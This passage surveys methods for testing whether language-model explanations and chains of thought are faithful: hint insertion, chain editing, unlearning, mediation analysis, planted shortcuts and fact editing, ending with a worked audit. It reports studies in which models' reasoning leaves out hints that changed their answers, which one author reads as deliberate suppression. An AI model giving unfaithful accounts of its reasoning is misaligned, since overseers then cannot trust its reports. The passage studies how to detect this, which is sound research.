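### Inserting a word or a hint

One test changes the input so that the answer changes, then checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe a version for post-hoc explanations that Atanasova and colleagues had proposed:

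1. The model answers the original question.
2. A helper model inserts words that change the answer.
3. The model explains its new answer.
4. The explanation fails if it does not mention the inserted words.

Suppose a model labels "a charming film" positive and "a charming foreign film" negative, and explains the second label by writing that the reviewer sounds unconvinced. The explanation fails because it leaves out "foreign", the word that changed the label.

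The prediction assumption has two halves, and one is safe to assume here: since the answer changed, the reasoning must have changed somewhere. But the model may not have used the inserted word as a reason. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an insertion may shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. For example, "foreign" might make the model read "charming" as condescending, and an explanation that cited only "charming" would then be partly right.

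For chains of thought, the inserted text is usually a hint about the answer, an approach that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. For example, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, where B is an option the model had not chosen. They kept the questions on which the model switched to B and checked whether the chain mentioned the hint as a reason.

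*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind, on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The six types of hint included a person's opinion, a visual pattern and information in the file's metadata. The 41,832 runs correspond to each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Among these, the share in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The types of hint acknowledged least often were appeals to consistency (35.5%) and opinions (53.9%). Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

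These rates depend on which evaluator decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and obtained overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For opinion hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rates also depend on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint and suppress it in their answers. But a keyword search can count a chain that mentions the hint only to dismiss it, and a short final answer leaves out much of the chain anyway.

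How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over hint types is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will acknowledge some other influence.

Some answers that change when a hint is added would have changed without it. Suppose a model chooses B in 10% of runs without the hint and in 40% with it. About a quarter of the B answers in the hinted runs would probably have been B anyway, and a chain of thought that leaves the hint out may be correct in those cases. An evaluator can estimate this share by asking each question several times without the hint. The evaluator can also insert a neutral sentence, such as "A Stanford professor has read this question", to test whether extra text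 alone changes the answer.

### Editing the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so an evaluator can also edit the chain and have the model answer again. Parcalabescu and Frank list four edits that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023.

| Edit | What counts as failure | What the verdict presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | The answer stays the same | The model could not reach the answer without the missing steps |
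| Replace the chain with dots | The answer stays the same | The model had no other route to the answer |
| Add a mistake to one step and regenerate the rest | The answer stays the same | A model that used the step would have followed the mistake |
| Paraphrase the beginning and regenerate the rest | The answer changes | The answer should depend on the meaning of the chain, not its exact wording |

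A model passes the paraphrase test if paraphrasing its chain of thought doesn't change its answer. An evaluator who concludes that the model reasoned the same way both times is relying on the contested half of the prediction assumption, that the same answer implies the same reasoning. A model that ignores its chain of thought also passes, because its answer doesn't depend on the chain.

The other three tests penalise an unchanged answer, which again relies on the linearity assumption. Suppose a model explains in two steps why 51 is not prime: its digits add up to 6, so it is divisible by 3, and it equals 3 × 17. Either step is enough for the answer, so if the evaluator deletes one, the model can use the other, just as "wonderful" made up for the loss of "great" in the film review. An evaluator who concludes that the deleted step was unused is assuming that each step contributes independently.

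Deleting both steps together would detect this redundancy, but the model may also have memorized that 51 is not prime. Lanham and colleagues found that chains of thought improved accuracy only slightly in their experiments. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the test then cannot distinguish a model that relies on the chain from one that relies on the question.

Adding a mistake to the chain creates another problem, because the model may correct it. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, the chain correctly states that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3, but the evaluator changes the product to 8. The model answers 6, and the test counts the chain as unfaithful because the answer doesn't reflect the mistake. But the model could have used the first step to correct the second. The test works better with mistakes that the model cannot detect from the question or the rest of the chain.

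### Unlearning a reasoning step

Editing the chain does not remove the same information from the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights instead:

1. The model answers a question directly and again with a chain of thought. The evaluator keeps the question only if the answers agree.
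2. The evaluator splits the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, the evaluator starts from the original model and trains it to make the sentence's content words less likely, while keeping its output on other reasoning steps close to the original.
4. The changed model answers the question directly, without a chain.
5. The chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer.

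They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of chains that counted as faithful under unlearning and under the test that adds a mistake. OpenbookQA contains elementary science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model | OpenbookQA, unlearning | OpenbookQA, mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistake |
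|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 46.2 | 38.5 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

Unlearning gave the higher percentage in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. To check that unlearning had not simply damaged the models, Tutek and colleagues asked each changed model 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, at least 94.8% of those answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU, measured for a sample of chains, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

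These controls rule out general damage to the model, but unlearning a sentence could still damage other information about the same topic. Unlearning "penguins eat fish" might also weaken the model's recall of where penguins live. The answer to a question about where they live could then change even though the model never used the unlearned sentence. Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between the strength of the unlearning and the share of changed answers, and interpreted it as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. Damage to related information would also produce such a correlation. Evaluators could check for this damage by testing the changed model on other questions about the same topic.

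The first step of the procedure uses the contested half of the prediction assumption. Tutek and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers the same way with and without the chain, because they think only agreement lets one confidently claim that the model reasoned the same way both times. But the answers can agree even when the reasoning differs. A model asked whether the Nile is longer than the Thames might answer "yes" directly because it remembers that the Nile is among the longest rivers. With a chain, it might recall both lengths and compare them. Unlearning the lengths would not change the direct answer, so the chain would fail the test even though the model had used it. The filter also excludes questions that the model can answer only with a chain, where the chain matters most.

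Redundancy can also make this test fail, because the test unlearns one sentence at a time. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer may mean that the model had several valid routes to the answer, that the unlearning failed, or that the chain was unfaithful. They therefore call their percentages a lower bound on faithfulness. More precisely, if the intended unlearning caused the changed answers, the percentages are a lower bound on the share of chains with at least one step that mattered. A chain with one such step and four invented ones still passes the test.

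In a study with 100 examples, Tutek and colleagues asked people how well each reasoning step supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of making the model unlearn the step, so how convincing a step looks is a poor guide to which steps to test.

### Whether an omitted hint makes a chain unfaithful

Young regards a model that changes its answer because of a hint and then gives an unrelated justification as unfaithful, with good reason. If the stated reasons had been enough for the hinted answer, the model should have given that answer without the hint too, because the question was the same. A reader who takes the justification as a full account will also wrongly predict that the model gives the same answer without the hint.

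Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model's calculation involves many influences at once, and any readable account has to leave some out. A chain can describe steps that the model used without mentioning the hint. The model may also never have recognised the hint as a hint, in which case, as Parcalabescu and Frank note, nobody should expect it to mention the hint.

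Zaman and Srivastava started with three small models, two from the Llama family and one from Gemma. Across three question sets and three types of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to these chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B in one setting. At least half of that model's chains counted as faithful under the unlearning test for every question set and type of hint.

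These results show that many chains contain something that affects the answer, but not that the chains are accurate. A false justification may also affect the answer once it is in the text. The unlearning test could also include only questions on which the model gave the hinted answer to the hinted prompt without writing a chain, so the model had a way to reach the answer that did not depend on one.

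Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the model mentions the hint if it gets more attempts. For each question they generated 128 chains and kept the n chains that led to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference.

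They take the rise as evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning every time but appeared in the text only sometimes. However, the rise can occur even if only a small share of chains mention the hint. If 13% of the chains for a question mention it, the chance of finding at least one among 16 is about 0.89, although 87% omit it. At a share of 0.1%, the chance is only about 0.02, so the flat curves for the other hints could reflect a much lower share. Defending a chain that omits the hint by citing one that mentions it also assumes that two runs with the same answer had the same reasons, which is again the contested half of the prediction assumption.

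The mediation analysis by Zaman and Srivastava is more informative. It combines questions and chains from different runs to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. The table gives invented probabilities of the hinted answer:

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | 0.95 |

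The direct effect is the change when only the question contains the hint, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect is the change when only the chain comes from the hinted run, 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. They sum to 0.70, but the total change is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is an interaction between the hint and the chain, so an evaluator who reports what share of the total each one caused assumes that the effects add.

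When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, although the chains did not mention the professor. Results for larger models were mixed. When the hint was in the metadata, the indirect effect was negative for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, so its chains shifted it away from the hinted answer.

An indirect effect shows that the chain influenced the answer, but it does not explain why the model argued for B. The hint may have led the model to generate arguments for B, and these arguments may then have made B more likely. In that case, the chain would accurately describe the later part of the process but omit the hint that started it.

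Much of the dispute is therefore about how to read the chain. If it is read as a complete account of what decided the answer, leaving out the hint makes it false. The omission does not refute a chain that is read only as a list of steps the model used, and the evaluator then needs to test the steps themselves. Under either reading, the evaluator can report the omission without calling it unfaithfulness. For example, Young found that 46.1% of the chains in the opinion-hint tests did not acknowledge an opinion that had changed the answer. Such omissions matter to anyone who needs to know the principal reasons for a decision.

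Such a report also depends on detecting mentions correctly. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with their own annotations in 80% of cases. But it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned it. The judge flags about 86 chains for every 100 that mention the hint, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the overall rate, but they still matter when the evaluator selects individual chains for further tests. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their tests on chains without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions stayed the same.

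### Rewriting the explanation and removing the words it cites

To test a post-hoc explanation, an evaluator can edit it slightly so that it supports another answer, then ask the model the original question in a separate session with the edited explanation as context. If the model switches to the other answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

The switch shows that the model follows such a text when it is in the prompt, but the model first answered without it. To conclude that the model used the explanation's reasons for its first answer, the evaluator has to assume that the same considerations affect its answer with and without the explanation. A model that follows any argument in its prompt will pass with every explanation, while a model that strongly favors its first answer may fail with an accurate one. An evaluator can detect the first problem by also testing an irrelevant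 argument for the other answer. If the model switches just as often, the test is measuring how easily any argument changes its answer.

In another test, researchers ask the model which words were important, remove them from the input, and ask the question again. The model should then respond that it lacks the information to answer. This is an erasure test, so redundant words and damaged sentences can distort the results here too. The model may also answer from general knowledge.

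In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two metrics to score self-explanations by four language models on six sets of questions. The first was the rewriting test, adapted from a 2024 framework by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy. The second averaged three scores, which measure whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions about it, whether rewriting the explanation for another answer changes the prediction, and whether the model detects that the cited words are missing. The two metrics gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, even though both include a form of rewriting.

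Part of this disagreement may come from the cutoff Dhaini and colleagues applied to the averaged score. They counted the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If the rewriting test passes three quarters of the explanations, the two metrics must disagree on at least half of them, even if both rank the explanations in the same order. If it passes half, two unrelated metrics would disagree on about half. Comparing the rankings, or giving both metrics the same pass rate, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the cutoff.

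The way the explanations were produced limits what the scores can show about faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues wanted examples that would help a model answer new questions, so they selected questions it had answered wrongly and had it explain the correct answers. These explanations can be useful and consistent with the model's later answers, but they cannot describe how it reached its original answers, because they justify different ones.

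### Consistency of outputs and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these output tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its answers and explanations fit together, but a model could produce the two by separate processes and still make them agree. In their view, nobody can judge whether a self-explanation is faithful without examining the model's inner workings, and even then it is unclear how much the two processes may differ.

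One study compared existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of cases that passed when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Chain cut short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
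| Chain replaced by dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Added mistake | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacts to changes in the prompt. It therefore passes tests where an unchanged answer counts as a pass and fails those where it counts as a failure. The hint test is of the first kind here because Parcalabescu and Frank count a case as passed if the hint has no effect, whereas Young excludes such cases. The two versions of Llama differ in the same way, but less strongly. The chat version does better on hints and paraphrases and worse on the three tests that damage the chain. Some of the disagreement between tests may therefore reflect how easily a model's answer changes. Evaluators can show this by reporting the share of changed answers next to each result.

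Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is convincing for explanations that pass, since different processes can produce consistent outputs, but it is weaker for explanations that fail. They themselves call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, and an evaluator can refute a claim about a model without seeing inside it. If an explanation states that an applicant's gender made no difference, and changing only the gender reliably changes the answer, the statement is false. Taken strictly, their objection would also apply to fidelity and erasure tests, which compare inputs and outputs too. Tests of outputs can therefore provide evidence about reasoning, but only through a premise that the evaluator has to defend.

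Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They describe it as a step closer to the model's workings but say it still measures self-consistency. Because Shapley values split interactions equally among the words involved, two different uses of the same words can produce similar values.

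Comparing an explanation with a different model gives weaker evidence, because it again relies on the model assumption that models with similar predictions reason alike. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that simple linear classifiers rely on for the same task. When DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct, its explanation mentioned more of the words that supported the answer and fewer of those that counted against it. Concluding that DeepSeek-R1 itself used these words would require the model assumption. Patil presents the result as agreement with outside evidence and does not draw that conclusion.

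Tutek and colleagues accept the criticism of tests that edit only the text, so they change the model's weights instead. They still measure whether the answer changes, and how to interpret a change depends on whether unlearning removed only what the sentence describes. Access to the model's internals therefore makes better tests possible, but those tests still rely on an assumption.

A test can use a model's internal state directly and still fail to check whether a description of that state is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network turns an internal state into English text and another reconstructs the state from that text. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does, just as a file name can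 identify a document without describing its contents.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the researchers identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If a chain of thought had contained the step "Dallas is in Texas", this result would support it much better than a consistent answer could, because the prediction about the replacement could have failed. The features came from a second network that Lindsey and colleagues had trained to imitate the model, so the support depends partly on how well that network represents the original. Analysing even one prompt this way also takes a lot of human work.

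## Choosing a test and checking it on models whose reasoning is known

Two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so an evaluator has to choose between them and justify the choice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice should be based on how the explanation will be used. Another approach is to check which test works best on models whose reasoning is known.

### Eight metrics in one form

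The table applies Shanklin and colleagues' common form to eight metrics. It lists features instead of words because some metrics come from work on images or tabular data. PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gap on important and unimportant features, respectively.

| Metric | What the evaluator compares with the full input | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
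| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | A small squared gap between predicted and observed change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of features, all of one size | Larger falls for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the score | One comparison |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top one, two, three features and so on | Large falls | Average |
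| PGI | Inputs with noise on the top features | Large changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | A blurred image with the top pixels restored step by step | High scores | Average |
| PGU | Inputs with noise on all but the top features | Small changes in either direction | Average |

Small differences in these choices can reverse a test's result. Deleting "sometimes" from "a sometimes tedious film" raised the score for "negative" from 0.80 to 0.95, so the rationale "sometimes" has a comprehensiveness of −0.15, which is poor. A version of PGI that deleted words would give the same rationale 0.15, which is good. PGI suits an explanation that lists whatever influenced the score, while comprehensiveness suits one that lists the support for the label.

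### Three explanations and three winners

To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues used the four-feature model mentioned earlier, whose score never falls when a feature is added. They compared three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale. For infidelity they deleted one feature at a time. These are their results, rescaled so that the full input scores 1:

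| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The one in the first row has a perfect infidelity score because it consists of the leave-one-out values. But its sufficiency is the worst of the three because features 1 and 2 alone score only 0.05.

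The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness comes from interactions. In an additive model, the two values for any rationale add up to the difference between the full score and the score of an empty input, so a rationale with higher comprehensiveness always has better sufficiency. Here that difference is 1, but the sums are 1.65, 1.40 and 1.65. If the two metrics rank rationales differently when both delete features the same way, the features must interact. Infidelity can conflict with the other two even in an additive model, because it depends on the size of the attributions, while the others depend only on which features rank highest.

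### Different questions or faulty instruments

Metrics could also disagree because of measurement error. On this view, they all measure the same quantity, faithfulness, but imperfectly, and validation can identify the best metric. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) takes this approach. It defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that the metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. An evaluator would then choose a metric with high diagnosticity and an acceptable running time.

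Shanklin and colleagues reply that the metrics measure different things. Each of their reconstructions ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does, and they attribute the remaining differences to what an explanation claims and which inputs the claim covers. In the four-feature example every value is exact, so there is no error for validation to remove. They accept that some disagreements are errors, such as those between two approximations of the same set of comparisons. Disagreements caused by the choice of what replaces a deleted feature could be either errors or differences in what is measured.

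But metrics with different formulas can still have the same target. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, yet both indicate temperature. The reply works because Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour, so the scores are not estimates of some hidden quantity. If faithfulness instead concerns the process that produced the decision, all eight metrics are indirect indicators of it, and we can ask which one detects it best. An evaluator who wants to know what happens when an applicant omits a sentence can choose the metric from that question alone, but one who wants to know how the model reasoned also needs to validate the metric.

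### What a credit denial settles

Shanklin and colleagues test their argument on the notices that American lenders send when they deny credit. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons listed in these notices. It groups related features into factors, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

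The purpose of the notice is a reason to choose a reference profile near the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see what fell short. One of the regulator's example methods also compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows a profile near the threshold, although their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

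The purpose gives less guidance on interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together:

| Factor | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 4 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

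A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would not know to check it, even though correcting it would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, correcting just one would change nothing, and both would get 0, like "great" and "wonderful" in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, so their case shows that knowing how an explanation will be used can narrow the options without settling the choice.

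### Transparent models and planted shortcuts

Validation requires a model whose reasoning the evaluator at least partly knows. The simplest is a transparent one, such as a short rule list or a linear classifier. The evaluator works out the correct explanation from the model's formula, runs the explanation method without giving it the formula, and compares the two explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail classifier served this purpose. A linear classifier has no interactions on its own scale, which favours methods that assume additivity, so the evaluator should also try a rule such as "negative if the review contains *tedious* without *never*".

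Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted known reasons in ordinary networks, because results from fully artificial data or transparent models may not hold for real data. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a made-up word that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the shortcut and set the label accordingly. Add these to the training data, and make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
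3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the first model gets almost every shortcut text right and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Explain the first model's decisions on the shortcut texts.
6. Measure precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut.

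They planted three kinds of shortcut in film reviews and in comments labelled for toxicity. The first was a single word, the second was a word that determined the label only if another special word was present, and the third was a pair of words whose order determined the label. The models trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Training on mixed data reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

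The table shows precision on the short SST-2 film reviews. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, which the evaluator has to reduce to a single number, for example by taking the list's length (the square root of the sum of squares) or its mean.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
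| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient found nearly every shortcut word, while the mean of the same gradient found fewer than half. Bastings and colleagues note that another group, using the mean, found only 12–13% of single-word shortcuts. Published results about "gradients" are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they combined the gradient's values.

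Methods that did well on one shortcut did not always do well on another. Gradient times input found all the single-word shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision on the longer IMDb reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut was a word in context. The best method for BERT was among the weaker ones for the LSTM. All the figures come from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

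In the test set for words in context, every text contains both special words, so a model that ignored the second word would still be right every time and pass the accuracy checks. A method that ranked only the first word highly would be correct about that model but have a precision of just 0.50. Bastings and colleagues made such a model less likely by adding one of the two words to some ordinary training texts without changing the label. An evaluator can test for this by giving the trained model texts that contain only the first word and checking that the word alone doesn't determine the predicted label.

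The planted rule also determines only which words should rank highest. The other words in a review may still change the score by unknown amounts, so the procedure cannot check the rest of the attribution.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Checking a test of self-explanations requires a different kind of known reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited facts in language models and tested whether faithfulness metrics preferred the explanation that matched the edit. In an invented example, an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should answer "yes" both before and after the edit when asked whether the tower is in Europe. After the edit, "It is in Rome, which is in Italy" should be the faithful explanation, and "It is in Paris, which is in France" the unfaithful one. Both explanations support the same answer,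 so a metric cannot distinguish them by the answer alone.

The figures below are diagnosticity scores from the first version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. Diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which the metric ranks the faithful explanation above the other. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. Multi-hop questions require several facts.

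| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Inserted word | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Chain cut short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
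| Chain replaced by dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Added mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Only the paraphrase test scored above that in all eight results, and the difference was significant in only five. On the multi-hop questions, no test was significantly better than guessing. Paraphrasing averages 0.55 in these figures and replacing the chain with dots averages 0.49, but the paper's abstract names the dots test as the best overall, so the ranking seems to have changed between versions.

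The values near zero for simulatability and the inserted-word test arise because both give yes-or-no verdicts, which are often the same for the faithful and the false explanation, and a tie counts as a miss. They do not mean that the tests rated the false explanation as more faithful. When Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the dots test on fact-checking with Qwen, diagnosticity was 0.008 for the yes-or-no version and 0.824 for the continuous one. Breaking ties at random would have raised the lower figure to about 0.5, so only part of the difference shows that the continuous version detects faithful explanations better.

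The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did for almost all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Where an edit failed, the supposedly unfaithful explanation may have been the true one, so neither the 0.94 nor the 0.32 for CC-SHAP on analogies is strong evidence of how well that test works.

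A successful edit does not guarantee that the model uses the new fact. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may not use all the information it encodes, since models encode grammatical features that are irrelevant to their task. The edited model might answer "yes" because it associates the tower with Europe, without using information about any city. Asking whether the tower is in Italy is a useful check, because the edit should change that answer.

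### How far success carries over

A method that finds a planted word may still fail on natural reasoning, which can combine many weak, redundant cues. Planted shortcuts are deliberately strong and simple, and the results for two-word shortcuts show that a small increase in complexity can make a method fail. Missing a planted word is more informative than finding one, because a method that misses a word that decides the label is unlikely to find subtler reasons in the same kind of network. A miss is still not conclusive, since a made-up word may affect a method differently from an ordinary one.

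Planting a shortcut also produces a new model. To apply the result to a model already in use, the evaluator has to assume that the explanation method works equally well on both. This assumption is more plausible if the two models have the same architecture and similar training data, and if the evaluator tests several kinds of shortcut. Equal accuracy on ordinary texts does not establish it.

### An audit of a sentiment classifier

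Suppose a website uses a transformer to label film reviews and highlights the three words with the highest attributions in each review (all numbers in this example are invented). Reviewers use the highlights to judge how rewording a review would change its label. An evaluator has 400 reviews that the model labelled negative.

This use determines the claim to test, which is that the label depends on the highlighted words and that someone who sees them can predict the effect of an edit better than someone who doesn't. The evaluator will test dependence by masking the three words and measuring how far the score falls. The website chose the words by ranking each one separately, which assumes that their effects add up, and the test assumes that the model handles masked reviews as it handles ordinary ones.

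The evaluator checks both assumptions first. Deleting pairs of words in 100 reviews gives a median gap of 0.01, but 20 reviews contain a pair with a gap above 0.20, nearly always involving a negation. Masking random words lowers the model's accuracy from 92% to 90%, while deleting them lowers it to 83%, so masking is the better choice here. The evaluator also trains a copy of the classifier with planted shortcuts, on which the attribution method has a precision of 0.97 for single words but 0.64 for a word in context. These results suggest that negation will cause problems, so the evaluator decides in advance to report the 80 reviews with negations separately.

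For the other test, a colleague edits each review so that the model's label changes for half of them. Five people guess the model's label for each edited review with the original highlights, and five others guess without them. This test relies on the model assumption, but if the highlights lead careful readers to wrong guesses, it relies only on the safe half of that assumption.

| | 320 reviews without negation | 80 reviews with negation | All 400 |
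|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after masking the highlighted words | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Fall after masking random words | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correct guesses without highlights | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Correct guesses with highlights | 86% | 66% | 82% |

Over all 400 reviews, the test results seem to conflict. The label clearly depends on the highlighted words, but a gain of two percentage points in correct guesses could be chance. The separate results show that the highlights helped readers with most reviews but misled them on reviews containing a negation.

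One review contains the phrase "the plot is never interesting", and the website highlighted "interesting" but not "never". Masking "interesting" lowers the score for "negative", so the word matters in this review. Readers concluded that the model treats "interesting" as criticism and guessed "negative" for the edited phrase "the plot is interesting", which the model labels positive. To test whether the problem is the choice of words or the format, the evaluator repeats the guessing for the 80 reviews with whole phrases highlighted, such as "never interesting", and 84% of the guesses are now correct. The method had mostly found the right part of the review, but readers needed to see more than a single word.

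The evaluator reports the results as behaviour, because going from correct predictions to the model's reasoning would require the contested half of the model assumption:

In 320 negative reviews without negation, masking the three highlighted words lowered the model's score by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.06 for random words. The highlights also raised readers' accuracy in predicting the effect of an edit from 81% to 86%. In 80 reviews with negation, masking the highlighted words lowered the score by only 0.22, and the highlights reduced readers' accuracy from 76% to 66%, so the website should highlight whole phrases in reviews with negation.
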